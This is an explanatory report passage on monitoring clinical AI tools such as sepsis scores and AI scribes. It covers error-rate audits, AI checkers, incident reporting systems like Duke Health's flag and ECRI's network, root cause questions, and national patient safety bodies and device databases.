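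The hospital cannot easily know that the tool prevented 150 deteriorations. It has to estimate how well the treatment works and how much more often staff give it because of the alerts. It must also assume, without being able to test this, that it has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. So far, Ansari and colleagues have shown that the method works in simulations. The method handles tools that make one prediction per patient, so hospitals cannot use it for a sepsis score that recalculates every 15 minutes.

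Hospitals have two simpler options. Before launch, they can calculate a new score without showing it to staff, as the Boston-area hospitals did. This gives them a baseline unaffected by alerts, but it doesn't measure drift after launch. After launch, they can track the share of patients who deteriorate among those who never trigger an alert. This remains a fair measure as long as the tool affects care only through its alerts. In the example, the share is 100 out of 9,000, or 1.1%. If it doubled, successful treatment of flagged patients could not explain the change.

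### Counting errors in AI-written notes

There is no single correct note for a consultation, so somebody has to compare the scribe's note with the conversation. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, carried out what they believed was the largest manual evaluation of this kind. They took 25 transcripts of primary care consultations from a research dataset and had GPT-4, now an old model, write notes under 18 set-ups, which produced 450 notes. They recruited 50 doctors as reviewers. Two reviewers checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for hallucinations, and checked the transcript for relevant statements missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

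| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Denominator | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. A transcript is much longer than a note and contains greetings, repetition and small talk that no doctor would write down. These sentences make the omission rate look lower. Counting errors per note, as in the table's last row, avoids this problem.

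Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true when comparing single errors, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. An audit that only checked whether each sentence in the note was true would have missed most of the major errors, including the omission of a penicillin allergy.

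A hallucination rate can also sound more reassuring per sentence than per note. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.5% per sentence means about four hallucinations in every ten notes. The choice of unit may partly explain why published rates differ so much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches the figure from Asgari and colleagues.

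Their averages combine good and bad set-ups of one model, so they don't describe any product on sale. In the preprint, all the authors were affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company that was developing such software. The differences between set-ups are more useful to a hospital than the averages. Rewriting the instructions cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes. Another change that seemed sensible, having the model list the facts before writing the note, raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with the same starting point. A vendor could make a change like this in a routine update.

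### Audits, feedback buttons and AI checkers

The most dependable check is for clinicians to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings. Notes that doctors complain about would make a scribe look worse than it is, and notes chosen by an enthusiastic user would make it look better. Reviewers need to check each note against the recording for hallucinations, and each recording against the note for omissions. In the transcripts that Asgari and colleagues used, checking for omissions meant reading about 110 sentences per consultation. They call human review of large amounts of data "expensive and unsustainable".

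Feedback buttons cost far less. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs up or thumbs down as an early warning. The Michigan nurses' complaints in 2020 show that users can quickly notice a problem with alerts they see, but users are much less likely to report a sepsis case that never triggered an alert or an allergy missing from a note. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints are unlikely to be enough on their own, and favours combining automated raters with expert review.

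An automated rater is usually a second language model that compares the note with the transcript and flags possible errors. It can read every note, while clinicians might read 1%. In the study by Fox and colleagues, clinicians upheld nearly all the AI-confirmed errors they looked at, but this doesn't show how many errors the AI reviewers missed. The results also depended on the AI reviewers' instructions, so a hospital that rewords its rater's prompt could make its scribe's performance appear to drift.

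A checker can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every major error. If 2% of notes contain a major error, a checker that approves every note will agree with clinicians 98% of the time. The hospital needs to know what share of notes with major errors the checker catches (its sensitivity) and what share of good notes it wrongly flags. Suppose it catches 80% of notes with major errors and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 notes, 200 have a major error. The checker flags 160 of these and 490 good ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. The checker is still useful, because clinicians can read 650 notes instead of 10,000. They should also read a random sample of the notes it approved to estimate how many notes with major errors it misses, which is 40 in this example.

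A checker may consistently miss errors that come from the speech recognition. If the word "penicillin" is missing from the transcript, a note that omits it will still match. Only someone who listens to the recording could find the omission. The checker can also drift, so the hospital should record the checker's version and retest it on a fixed set of notes after each update.

### Why rare errors are expensive to detect

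Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an update has raised its scribe's major error rate from 1% to 2% of notes. It audits a sample from before the update and another from after. By the usual standards, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (the power). The number of notes it needs in each sample is approximately:

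n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.01, p₂ is 0.02, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power. The formula gives about 2,300 notes for each period. At ten minutes a note, clinicians would need roughly 770 hours to review both samples. A health system that audits 200 notes a week would need nearly three months for each sample, and a clinic that audits 50 a month would need almost four years. An audit of this size would still miss a real doubling one time in five.

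A hospital can review fewer notes by auditing only the visits where the error could occur. Suppose patients mention an allergy in one visit in ten, and the scribe omits it in 10% of those visits, or 1% of all visits. To detect a doubling of the omission rate, from 10% to 20% of the visits with an allergy, the hospital would need about 200 notes per period by the same formula. It could find these visits by searching transcripts for words such as "allergic". This audit would not measure other errors, so the hospital should choose to audit the errors most likely to injure someone.

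Clinics can also pool their results. If 46 clinics each audited 50 notes in a month from the same version of an AI scribe, they would have 2,300 audited notes in total. This would work only if the vendor told them which version they were using.

### What hospitals' own monitoring has found

Some hospitals have published results from their monitoring, mostly for predictive tools. Dutta and colleagues report that Mass General Brigham calculated the AUC of the second version of Epic's model every week from March to August 2024 and found no drift. This is reassuring, but the check covered less than six months, during which the hospital did not change the model and staff could not see its scores. It therefore could not show what would happen once nurses began to act on alerts.

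On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out sepsis scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had already met the criteria by then and so dropped out of the analysis. The score caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. A hospital that reported only the 60% would hide this gap and leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest.

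Joyce and colleagues describe dashboards at Duke Health that track AI-related problems by tool, place and severity, but give no figures from them. Published results tend to come from large academic systems with their own data scientists, so they probably overstate how well the field as a whole is doing. In 2024, only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI tools after introducing them, and most of those had no continuous drift detection, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

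Neither vendors nor health systems reliably monitor AI tools after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), researchers interviewed people who work with these tools and found that most institutions monitored them ad hoc. A senior informatics doctor at a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each tool once a year.

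## Reporting and investigating events that involve AI

An audit may show that 2% of an AI scribe's notes contain a major error, but someone still has to find the patients those errors harmed. That search usually starts when a staff member files a report. Suppose the clinic that left the penicillin allergy out of the woman's note belongs to the same health system as the emergency department that later gave her amoxicillin. An emergency nurse files an incident report about the allergic reaction. To trace the reaction to the scribe, someone who knows how the tool works has to see the report while the evidence still exists.

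### What counts as an AI safety event

Health systems have no standard definition of an AI safety event, but Medicare offers one that doctors can choose to use. Medicare adjusts many doctors' pay according to their performance, and they can earn credit by completing "improvement activities" from a list. The *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, includes a new activity for 2026 on patient safety and AI. To claim credit for it, a practice adds a field for "AI-attributable events" to its reporting system and writes procedures for identifying harm and preventing it from happening again. The definition in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions.

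That wording covers even a simple dose calculator, but it may leave out a scribe that only drafts notes. The word "attributable" is a bigger problem, because the nurse can't know what caused the reaction before an investigation. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, would also review events in which AI's contribution is uncertain but plausible, which suits a reporter much better. They include events in which a clinician used an unapproved chat tool for patient care, but not those in which a patient consulted a chatbot at home.

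Bad advice that nobody follows is harder to classify. In Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs data science at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, asks whether a clinician rightly disregarding an AI recommendation counts as an event. Many clinicians may see this as a normal part of working with AI and never report it. Reporting every case would also be unworkable for a sepsis score that produces several false alerts for each true one. A health system could ask staff to report advice that would have hurt a patient if a colleague had followed it, and leave routine false alerts to performance monitoring.

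### Duke Health's system

Duke Health staff report events that involved an algorithm through the ordinary Safety Reporting System, which now has an AI flag for them. According to Joyce and colleagues, these reports typically come from patient relations staff or people who use the tools.

The flag adds an AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team to the normal safety review. They work with the tool's clinical owner and its "model owner", Duke's term for the technical owner, to find the cause. The clinical reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, why it happened and what should change. If the patient was not harmed, the reviewer also records the potential for harm. The two owners then make the changes. High-severity events go to the leaders of AI governance "in a timely fashion", though Joyce and colleagues give no deadline.

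Duke keeps a separate store for concerns about AI that are not safety events, such as a tool that is hard to use, treats some groups of patients unfairly or does not fit how a ward works. Staff can send these concerns to an issues inbox. The clinical reviewer also enters safety events there, so the governance team can look at both together. If doctors had been complaining for weeks that the scribe's new summaries were too short, the team could connect those complaints with the woman's reaction.

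Duke's dashboards count issues, safety events and high-severity events, with separate categories for harm, mitigated harm and near misses. Duke shows the dashboards to leaders and to the committees for AI governance, patient safety and quality. The counts are "normalized", but Joyce and colleagues don't say what Duke divides them by. The divisor matters because five events from a scribe used in 200,000 visits are less worrying than five from a tool used 500 times. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, suggest counting harm and near misses per exposure, which could mean per use of the tool.

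The design of Duke's system is sensible, but so far only Duke's own staff have described it. Duke has not published how many events staff have flagged, how many turned out to involve AI, or whether the system has reduced harm. It may be too early for those results. Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke's AI evaluation and governance programme and co-wrote the paper by Joyce and colleagues, said in March 2026 that Duke was still "introducing" the flag, Healthcare Innovation reported.

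### When nobody ticks the box

The flag's weakness is that the reporter has to suspect that AI was involved. The emergency nurse has no reason to, and the VA inspectors' search found no reports that mentioned AI. MedStar Health's form has a similar option, which Raj Ratwani called a weak solution. MedStar uses it as an immediate precaution while it works towards testing its AI tools at regular intervals.

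Clear reporting instructions help a little. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) asks Pennsylvania's hospitals to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the event description, name the product, and explain the context, contributing factors and outcome. This makes reports easier to find later.

The health system can also let safety staff add the flag during triage, when they sort reports by type and severity. According to Joyce and colleagues, some health systems already send every report that may involve a clinical AI tool to governance staff or to an AI expert on the safety team. If the record marks AI-written text, software could add the flag automatically. That would work well while few notes come from an AI scribe, but once most do, nearly every report would carry a flag. The expert would then have to pick out the reports where the record may have been wrong, such as an allergic reaction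 in a patient with no allergies on record.

### What investigators need to ask

If the triage nurse sends the report to an AI reviewer, the reviewer's first job is to stop the software from deleting the recording, the draft and the logs. The root cause analysis can then cover the usual questions about staffing, training and communication, plus several that an ordinary analysis would not include.

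| Subject | Why it matters | What to ask about the missing allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier may have changed the tool since staff last tested it | Did the scribe omit allergies before the update three weeks earlier? |
| Input data | A tool can work correctly on missing or outdated information | Did the microphone pick up the woman's answer, and is "penicillin" in the transcript? |
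| Prompt | Small changes in instructions can change what a language model leaves out | Did the new instructions limit the summary to the reason for the visit? |
| Display | The screen affects what a user notices | Did the draft have an empty allergy heading, or no heading at all? |
| Reliance | A user may accept an output without checking it | How long did the doctor have the draft open, and how many others did the doctor sign that day? |
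| Other patients | The same fault can affect everyone whose notes came from that version | Which other patients mentioned an allergy that is missing from their notes? |

Investigators should also ask what would probably have happened without the tool. A doctor typing the note might have forgotten the allergy too. If the clinic's typed notes omit allergies just as often, removing the scribe would not make patients safer.

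Investigators are most likely to misjudge the doctor's reliance on the AI. People often follow a machine's mistakes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect them. Investigators may still conclude that the doctor who signed the note should have read it more carefully, but if most doctors would have missed the omission, telling one of them to be careful won't prevent similar errors.

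Mui and colleagues recommend tracing the whole path from the patient's information through the tool, the screen and the user's decision to the effect on care. They model this on the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons learn by discussing cases that went badly. They say frontline staff should report the event, the tool's output and what a safe output would have been. Investigators should later look for the tool's version, settings and logs, and compare how the tool was used with its approved use.

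The division is sensible, though the proposed staff form has 12 fields, including one for supporting literature, which a nurse on a busy shift is unlikely to fill in. More usefully, the proposal would let a review go ahead even if the supplier won't disclose the tool's version or nobody kept the logs. Investigators would record the gap as a weakness for the health system to fix. Otherwise, the most poorly documented tools would escape review.

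### Classifying the cause

A health system that wants to compare events also has to classify them. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into those in a tool's input and output, with specific types under each. The paper applies the scheme to chatbots for patients and to an ambient scribe. These categories describe the software well but don't cover what the doctor did with the scribe's draft.

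Mui and colleagues use four labels: the trigger that exposed the weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care, and the corrective action. They tried the labels on five cases, using answers from commercial language models. In one case, a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks for more methotrexate. Patients normally take this drug once a week for arthritis, and taking it daily can kill them. Her old records don't show how often she takes it, but her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and the model recommends a refill to be taken daily.

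The trigger is the incomplete record combined with the bottle's label. The mechanism is that the model treats a wrong source as correct, and the effect on care is a dangerous recommendation. The corrective actions include a fixed software rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review.

Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications across the five cases, but both co-wrote the paper, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are reliable. The cases also end with the model's answer, before any doctor acts on it, so the clinicians never had to separate the model's error from a user's reliance on it.

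Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, doubts that better categories can fully solve the problem. His example is ordering software that lets a physician enter the same drug twice. Depending on the classification scheme, a safety team could file this as a medication error, a data entry mistake, a workflow problem or poor software design. Each label suggests a different remedy, and "use error" tends to put the responsibility on the user. Jabin would keep classification but read it alongside other evidence. A safety team would therefore keep the full account of the event with its label.

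### Finding the other patients

One report can uncover a fault that affects a whole hospital. The Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart monitor alarms. She tested the other nurses' pagers on her unit and found that none worked. She assigned a nurse to watch the monitor screen and called the nursing supervisor. The fault affected the entire hospital, and no other unit had noticed. AI wasn't involved, but an investigation of an AI tool also needs to check whether a reported fault affects other users and units.

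For the scribe, investigators would look at every note since the update. If the clinic sees 100 patients each working day, the scribe would have written about 5,000 notes in the ten weeks between the update and the woman's reaction. Staff could narrow these down by searching the visit transcripts for allergy words, as in an audit. But if the supplier deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, staff could search only about 2,000 of them. For the other 3,000 visits, the clinic could add a reminder to each patient's record for the next clinician to ask about allergies again.

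The safety team then has to decide how to count what it finds. Whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many is unsettled, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). If the search finds 40 missing allergies, a single entry would make the problem look small on a dashboard, while 40 entries could make the mistakes look unrelated. The team could record one fault and link every affected patient to it.

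### Correcting the fault and reporting back

The clinic should first return the scribe to its old version or switch it off. A lasting fix might be a separate allergy field that the doctor has to complete before signing. Mui and colleagues want every corrective action to have a named owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan. Here, the clinical owner might check a month later whether doctors are filling in the field properly or just typing "none" to get past it.

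To reproduce the error, the supplier needs the scribe's version, the transcript, the draft note and the note the scribe should have written, with the patient's identity removed. It can then warn other customers. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to agree a process for this with each supplier and to involve the tool's clinical owner. The clinic also has to tell the woman what happened and correct every copy of her record.

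Investigators should tell the nurse who filed the report what they found. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* notes that several publications give a lack of direct feedback as a reason for under-reporting. Feedback matters particularly here because the nurse reported a drug reaction and would otherwise never learn that an AI scribe caused it. Knowing this, the nurse may suspect an error in the record the next time a patient reacts to a drug.

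### Under-reporting and blame

The federal inspectors found that hospitals had missed about half of harm events, and other estimates of the share missed are higher. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that official reports omit over 95% of the events documented in medical records. According to *Bending the patient safety curve*, many studies have found that voluntary reporting and manual root cause analysis detect less than 10% of safety problems.

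*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists three reasons device events go unreported: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where people commonly don't report. AI makes staff even less likely to connect an event with the device. It also gives them more reason to fear blame, since a doctor who reports an error in an AI note they signed is also reporting their own failure to catch it. A doctor who used an unapproved chat tool risks even more by reporting an error.

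Minutes of a June 2026 meeting of PTAC (2026), a federal committee that advises on how Medicare pays doctors, include the point that fear of punishment often discourages transparency. But health systems can't ignore reckless use. Joyce and colleagues would retrain users where necessary and remove access for serious misuse. Mui and colleagues want reviews to avoid blame but keep accountability, and would treat the use of an unapproved tool as a failure of governance and workflow. A health system could combine these approaches by promising not to punish anyone for what they report, and removing access only from people who carry on after a warning. In the United States, some review documents may qualify for legal protection if the health system conducts the review within its arrangements with a patient safety organisation.

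If these measures work, the number of reports will rise. Pennsylvania received more than 300,000 reports of all kinds in 2024, a record, and Jones sees the increase partly as a sign of better reporting. About 96% described events that caused no serious harm. A hospital that adds an AI flag should expect more reports of AI events in the first year, and its board should not take the increase as proof that the tools are getting worse. Regular audits of the tools would help show whether they are.

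### What ECRI's survey can tell us

ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, published a survey in August 2026 of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Asked about the past year, 31% said they had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), followed by clinical chatbots and decision support built into health records (31% each).

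ECRI counted the people who answered yes, so none of these figures is an error rate, which is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of outputs checked. A safety director whose hospital's scribe makes one error in 10,000 notes and another whose scribe makes one in ten could both truthfully answer yes. The respondents reported what they believed, and ECRI does not say that anyone checked the outputs. The 9% is about 11 people, some of whom may work at the same hospital and have had the same event in mind. An error that "reached a patient" did not necessarily hurt anyone.

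Calculating a rate of harmful AI recommendations requires counting all the encounters reviewed, not only the harmful ones. In a study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%) at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. This is still a rate of harmful advice, not of injury. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events attributed to the AI.

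In ECRI's survey, 35% of respondents, about 43 people, were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong AI output in a year. This may be the survey's most useful finding, because most respondents had jobs that require them to know about safety problems. The sample is too small to represent American hospitals, but the result fits what the VA inspectors found.

### A separate channel or a field in the existing system

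Health systems can collect reports of events involving AI through a field in the reporting system staff already use, or through a separate channel. Joyce and colleagues favour the field because it avoids duplicate work and lets a health system learn across tools. Mui and colleagues also advise against a parallel system, and Medicare's improvement activity takes the same approach. Staff already know where to report a fall or a wrong dose, and a second form would give them another reason not to report. Many events also have several causes, such as a short-staffed emergency department and an error in the record, and one investigation should cover them all.

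Drug safety reporting provides an argument for a separate channel for AI reports. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* notes that patients, carers, health professionals and manufacturers can all report suspected drug reactions, and that these reports include details such as the dose and batch number. An AI report could similarly record the tool's version, input and output, which general incident forms usually have no place for. Software logs can't replace such a report because they may lack the clinical context. A dedicated channel could also send reports straight to people who understand the technology, and take minor complaints that would clutter the main system. ECRI has opened a dedicated route for AI reports from across the country, which runs alongside hospitals' own systems.

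Within a hospital, the field is better than a separate channel, which can only receive reports from people who already suspect AI. The emergency nurse would never have used a separate channel. The specialist details can be collected after a reviewer recognises that a tool may be involved.

Duke combines the two approaches, with a flag for safety events and an inbox for everything else. Staff still have to decide what counts as a safety event. A doctor who adds a missing allergy before signing may see this near miss as an annoying software fault and send it to the inbox, or not report it at all. If many doctors do this, the count of near misses will be too low. A single form would avoid this problem because staff would describe what happened and reviewers would decide where it belongs.

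## What national patient safety centres can add

A national patient safety centre collects safety reports from across a country or a national health service, analyses them and issues warnings, so it can detect problems that are too rare for a single health system to notice. Suppose an update to an AI scribe leads to one serious drug reaction in every 100,000 visits. A health system with 200,000 visits a year would have two such reactions annually. If staff report one injury in 20, that system would receive about one report a decade. A national centre covering 50 health systems of that size would receive about five reports a year naming the same scribe, which should be enough to prompt someone to contact the vendor.

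Pooled reports also help locate a fault. If all five come from one hospital, the cause is probably something local, such as a setting or a badly placed microphone. If they come from five regions in the same month, the update is a more likely cause. The centre can then warn every other hospital that uses the scribe. A clinic that finds the fault alone can protect its own patients, but it has no list of the vendor's other customers to warn.

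Hospitals' figures can be combined only if they count the same things. If one hospital records every corrected draft as a near miss and another records only injuries, their combined total would not be meaningful. A national centre is well placed to set a common definition, as the VA's centre now plans to do.

The reports also have to name the tool, or the centre will see only a hundred unrelated drug reactions.

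A national centre can't watch what a tool produces each day or switch the tool off. Reports reach it days or weeks after the event, and neither the centre nor a hospital can work out an error rate from them. Someone in the hospital has to notice if, for example, a sepsis score stops sending alerts on a Friday night.

### Which bodies exist, and what has happened to them

The VA's National Center for Patient Safety is the nearest American equivalent, but it covers only the veterans' health service. It can see reports from every VA hospital, and federal law keeps the VA's quality-review records confidential. The changes VHA promised after VA OIG's review of AI chat tools are not due until April 2027.

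Other American hospitals can send reports to a patient safety organisation, an independent body on a federal list. Under a 2005 law, these reports are confidential and lawyers generally can't use them in court. HHS's *PIA AHRQ Patient Safety Organization Privacy Protection Center* describes how a federal contractor system makes the data non-identifiable before it enters the Network of Patient Safety Databases, which AHRQ runs. This protects hospitals, but an analyst who spots a cluster of reports in the national data can't call the hospital to ask which version of an AI scribe it was using.

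Participation is voluntary for the organisations too, and two have recently left. Vizient's organisation gave up its listing on 7 January 2026 and had 90 days to notify its hospitals and dispose of their protected data, according to PolicyRisk's *Patient Safety Organizations*. The software company symplr's organisation also gave up its listing, on 8 April, according to PolicyRisk's *Symplr PSO Says Goodbye*. Their hospitals need another organisation if they want to keep reporting under legal protection.

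In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed roughly half the remaining staff of AHRQ, the federal agency behind the programme, according to Healthbeat's *What's lost* (2025). AHRQ still listed the national databases on its website in September 2026, but it is doubtful that the agency can take on AI as well after such deep cuts. In HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, federal inspectors recommended aligning the programme better with other federal safety efforts, involving patients, clarifying how the national databases protect and use hospitals' data, and adopting newer technology such as AI. AHRQ agreed to all four recommendations. The first is still open, with an update due in March 2027.

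In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US health department to work with patient safety organisations on a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, and on a central repository for them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

England separates collecting reports from investigating them. NHS England runs the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE), which recorded 829,300 events in the first three months of 2026, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*. The VA's system receives less than a quarter that many in a year. Hospitals have a contractual duty to connect to LFPSE, but they choose which events to record, except for some deaths and cases of severe harm, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*. Patients can also file reports. NHS England uses these for national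 learning but does not investigate them individually or reply, according to its page *Record a patient safety event*.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) chooses a small number of safety problems and investigates them in depth. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents. The law prohibits unauthorised disclosure of what people tell them (known as a "safe space"). Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) compares HSSIB with Britain's air accident investigators and notes that, unlike the care regulator, HSSIB cannot penalise NHS bodies. A doctor who signed a faulty AI note without reading it might admit this only to HSSIB.

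This year the government proposed, in its Health Bill, to abolish HSSIB and move its work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and prosecutes hospitals. Safety managers feared that staff would speak less openly to investigators inside a regulator, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The government dropped the plan in October, and an update to the health department (DHSC) fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) confirms that HSSIB will keep its current legal status. The bill would still abolish NHS England and move its functions to the department or elsewhere in the system, according to DHSC's *Health Bill summary fact sheet*. The House of Lords had not finished examining the bill in October.

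In 2025, Australia's Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care published guidance for clinicians on what to check before, during and after using an AI tool. The commission can set common expectations, but hospitals and state governments run the incident reporting systems, so it has no national collection of reports to search for failing products.

| Body | What it receives | Legal protection | What it can do | Status in late 2026 |
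|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA National Center for Patient Safety | About 180,000 reports a year from VA hospitals | Quality-review records are confidential | Oversee VA safety programmes and issue alerts | Operating; AI changes due by April 2027 |
| US patient safety organisations | Voluntary reports from their member providers | Strong: confidential and mostly barred from court | Analyse and advise | Operating, but two left the list this year |
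| AHRQ | Non-identifiable data from those organisations | Identities removed | Publish national data; list and delist organisations | Operating after deep staff cuts |
| LFPSE (England) | About 829,000 records a quarter | Records anonymised, but no safe space | Supply data for national alerts | Operating; its parent body faces abolition |
| HSSIB (England) | Evidence its investigators collect | Safe space | Compel evidence and recommend changes | Government has dropped plan to abolish it |

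A national system doesn't guarantee that hospitals learn from one another, even in England, where the formal arrangements look the strongest. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* examines electronic prescribing software, which hospitals have used for much longer than AI scribes. Investigators found that lessons often spread through informal networks and did not reach every hospital. Many hospitals lacked the skills or resources to assess the risks themselves. HSSIB also found that nobody at national level oversaw or enforced compliance with the legal safety standards for digital tools, including those that require a hazard log for an AI scribe.

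More investigations may not help much either. According to DHSC, a government-commissioned review in 2025 found that safety investigations in England produced many recommendations without tangible improvements.

*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), announces an investigation that could fill a large gap. It will study how AI scribes have harmed or could harm adults in acute hospitals, and who locally and nationally considers themselves accountable. Early evidence suggested that systems for recognising and reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone was spotting new risks. The report is due in summer 2027, by which time many more hospitals will probably have bought scribes.

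### ECRI's reporting network

In August 2026 ECRI, the American safety non-profit, added a route for reporting AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices and other technology since 1972. Anyone working in health care can use it for free to report an injury, a wrong output that someone caught in time, or an AI tool that behaved unsafely. The tool does not have to be a medical device, so a doctor could report an AI scribe or a chat tool.

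ECRI's clinicians and engineers sort each report by urgency, investigate it and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk to other patients, ECRI sends manufacturers, hospitals and regulators a hazard report that describes the problem and recommends ways to reduce the risk. If an AI scribe has started leaving allergies out of its notes, for example, the hazard report might advise clinics to record allergies in a separate field until the vendor fixes the fault.

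This is close to what a national centre would do, and ECRI has relevant experience, as its separate patient safety organisation has gathered more than 8 million reports. The sender gets better feedback than a member of the public gets from the English service.

But ECRI has no power to make a vendor hand over logs or a list of affected customers, and hospitals are free to ignore its warnings. Like any separate reporting channel, its network will receive reports mostly from people who already suspect an AI tool and know the network exists. The network promises confidentiality, but that promise is weaker than the legal protection for reports to a patient safety organisation. A cautious hospital lawyer may prefer to send reports there instead, which would split the evidence between the two.

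A private body can also change its priorities, as Vizient and symplr did when they gave up their listings. ECRI asks hospitals to keep reporting through state, federal and other channels as well as its network. It says that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

### How device databases differ

Medical device regulators already run national databases, but these collect different information from a patient safety centre and serve a different purpose. Device reports start with a product, and regulators use them to decide whether it is defective and whether its maker needs to correct it or take it off the market. A patient safety report begins with something that happened to a patient, and may describe a short-staffed ward, a confusing screen and a missed phone call.

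The regulator has powers that a safety centre lacks, but only over devices, and in Britain this now leaves out many scribes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, recently stated in guidance that a product intended only to transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device under current rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. NHS England's 2025 advice was broader and treated scribes that summarise with generative AI as likely devices.

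The MHRA received only five reports about AI scribes in one 12-month period through its Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports on medicines and devices. They concerned incorrect information, patients' consent and errors in saving files. According to Patient Safety Learning, experts had expected more reports and thought that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Doctors in a single American health system commented on hundreds of scribe drafts, so it is very unlikely that only five things went wrong across the UK.

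AI tools are also hard to find in these databases. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, researchers searched the databases of several countries' regulators and had to design a new search for each. Device names and terms varied, and the standard naming system had no codes for AI. The researchers tried to automate the sorting with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough. The international codes for device problems include a software category, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* says it covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so a frozen screen and a missed tumour could end up under the same heading.

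### What the FDA's database shows about AI

Babic, Cohen and colleagues' *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) is the largest test of whether a device database can track AI harm. They linked 823 AI devices to reports in MAUDE, the US FDA's public database of device problems, and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device.

Two products accounted for 594 of the 943: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter used with a phone app. Yet radiology accounted for 956 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026).

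The microbe identifier and the glucose meter may not be the most dangerous AI devices. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out, and nobody knows how often people used each device. The type of error may also affect whether anyone reports it. A person with diabetes can repeat a test that gives a strange glucose reading and complain about the meter. A radiologist who finds a bleed that the software missed will probably write the correct report and move on to the next scan without reporting the software's error.

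About 91% of the reports described malfunctions and 9% injuries. Two were classed as deaths, both in users of the glucose meter. The family in one case later clarified that the death was unrelated to the meter, and there was no sign that the meter had played a part in the other.

Many reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger than in reports on medical devices generally.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices generally |
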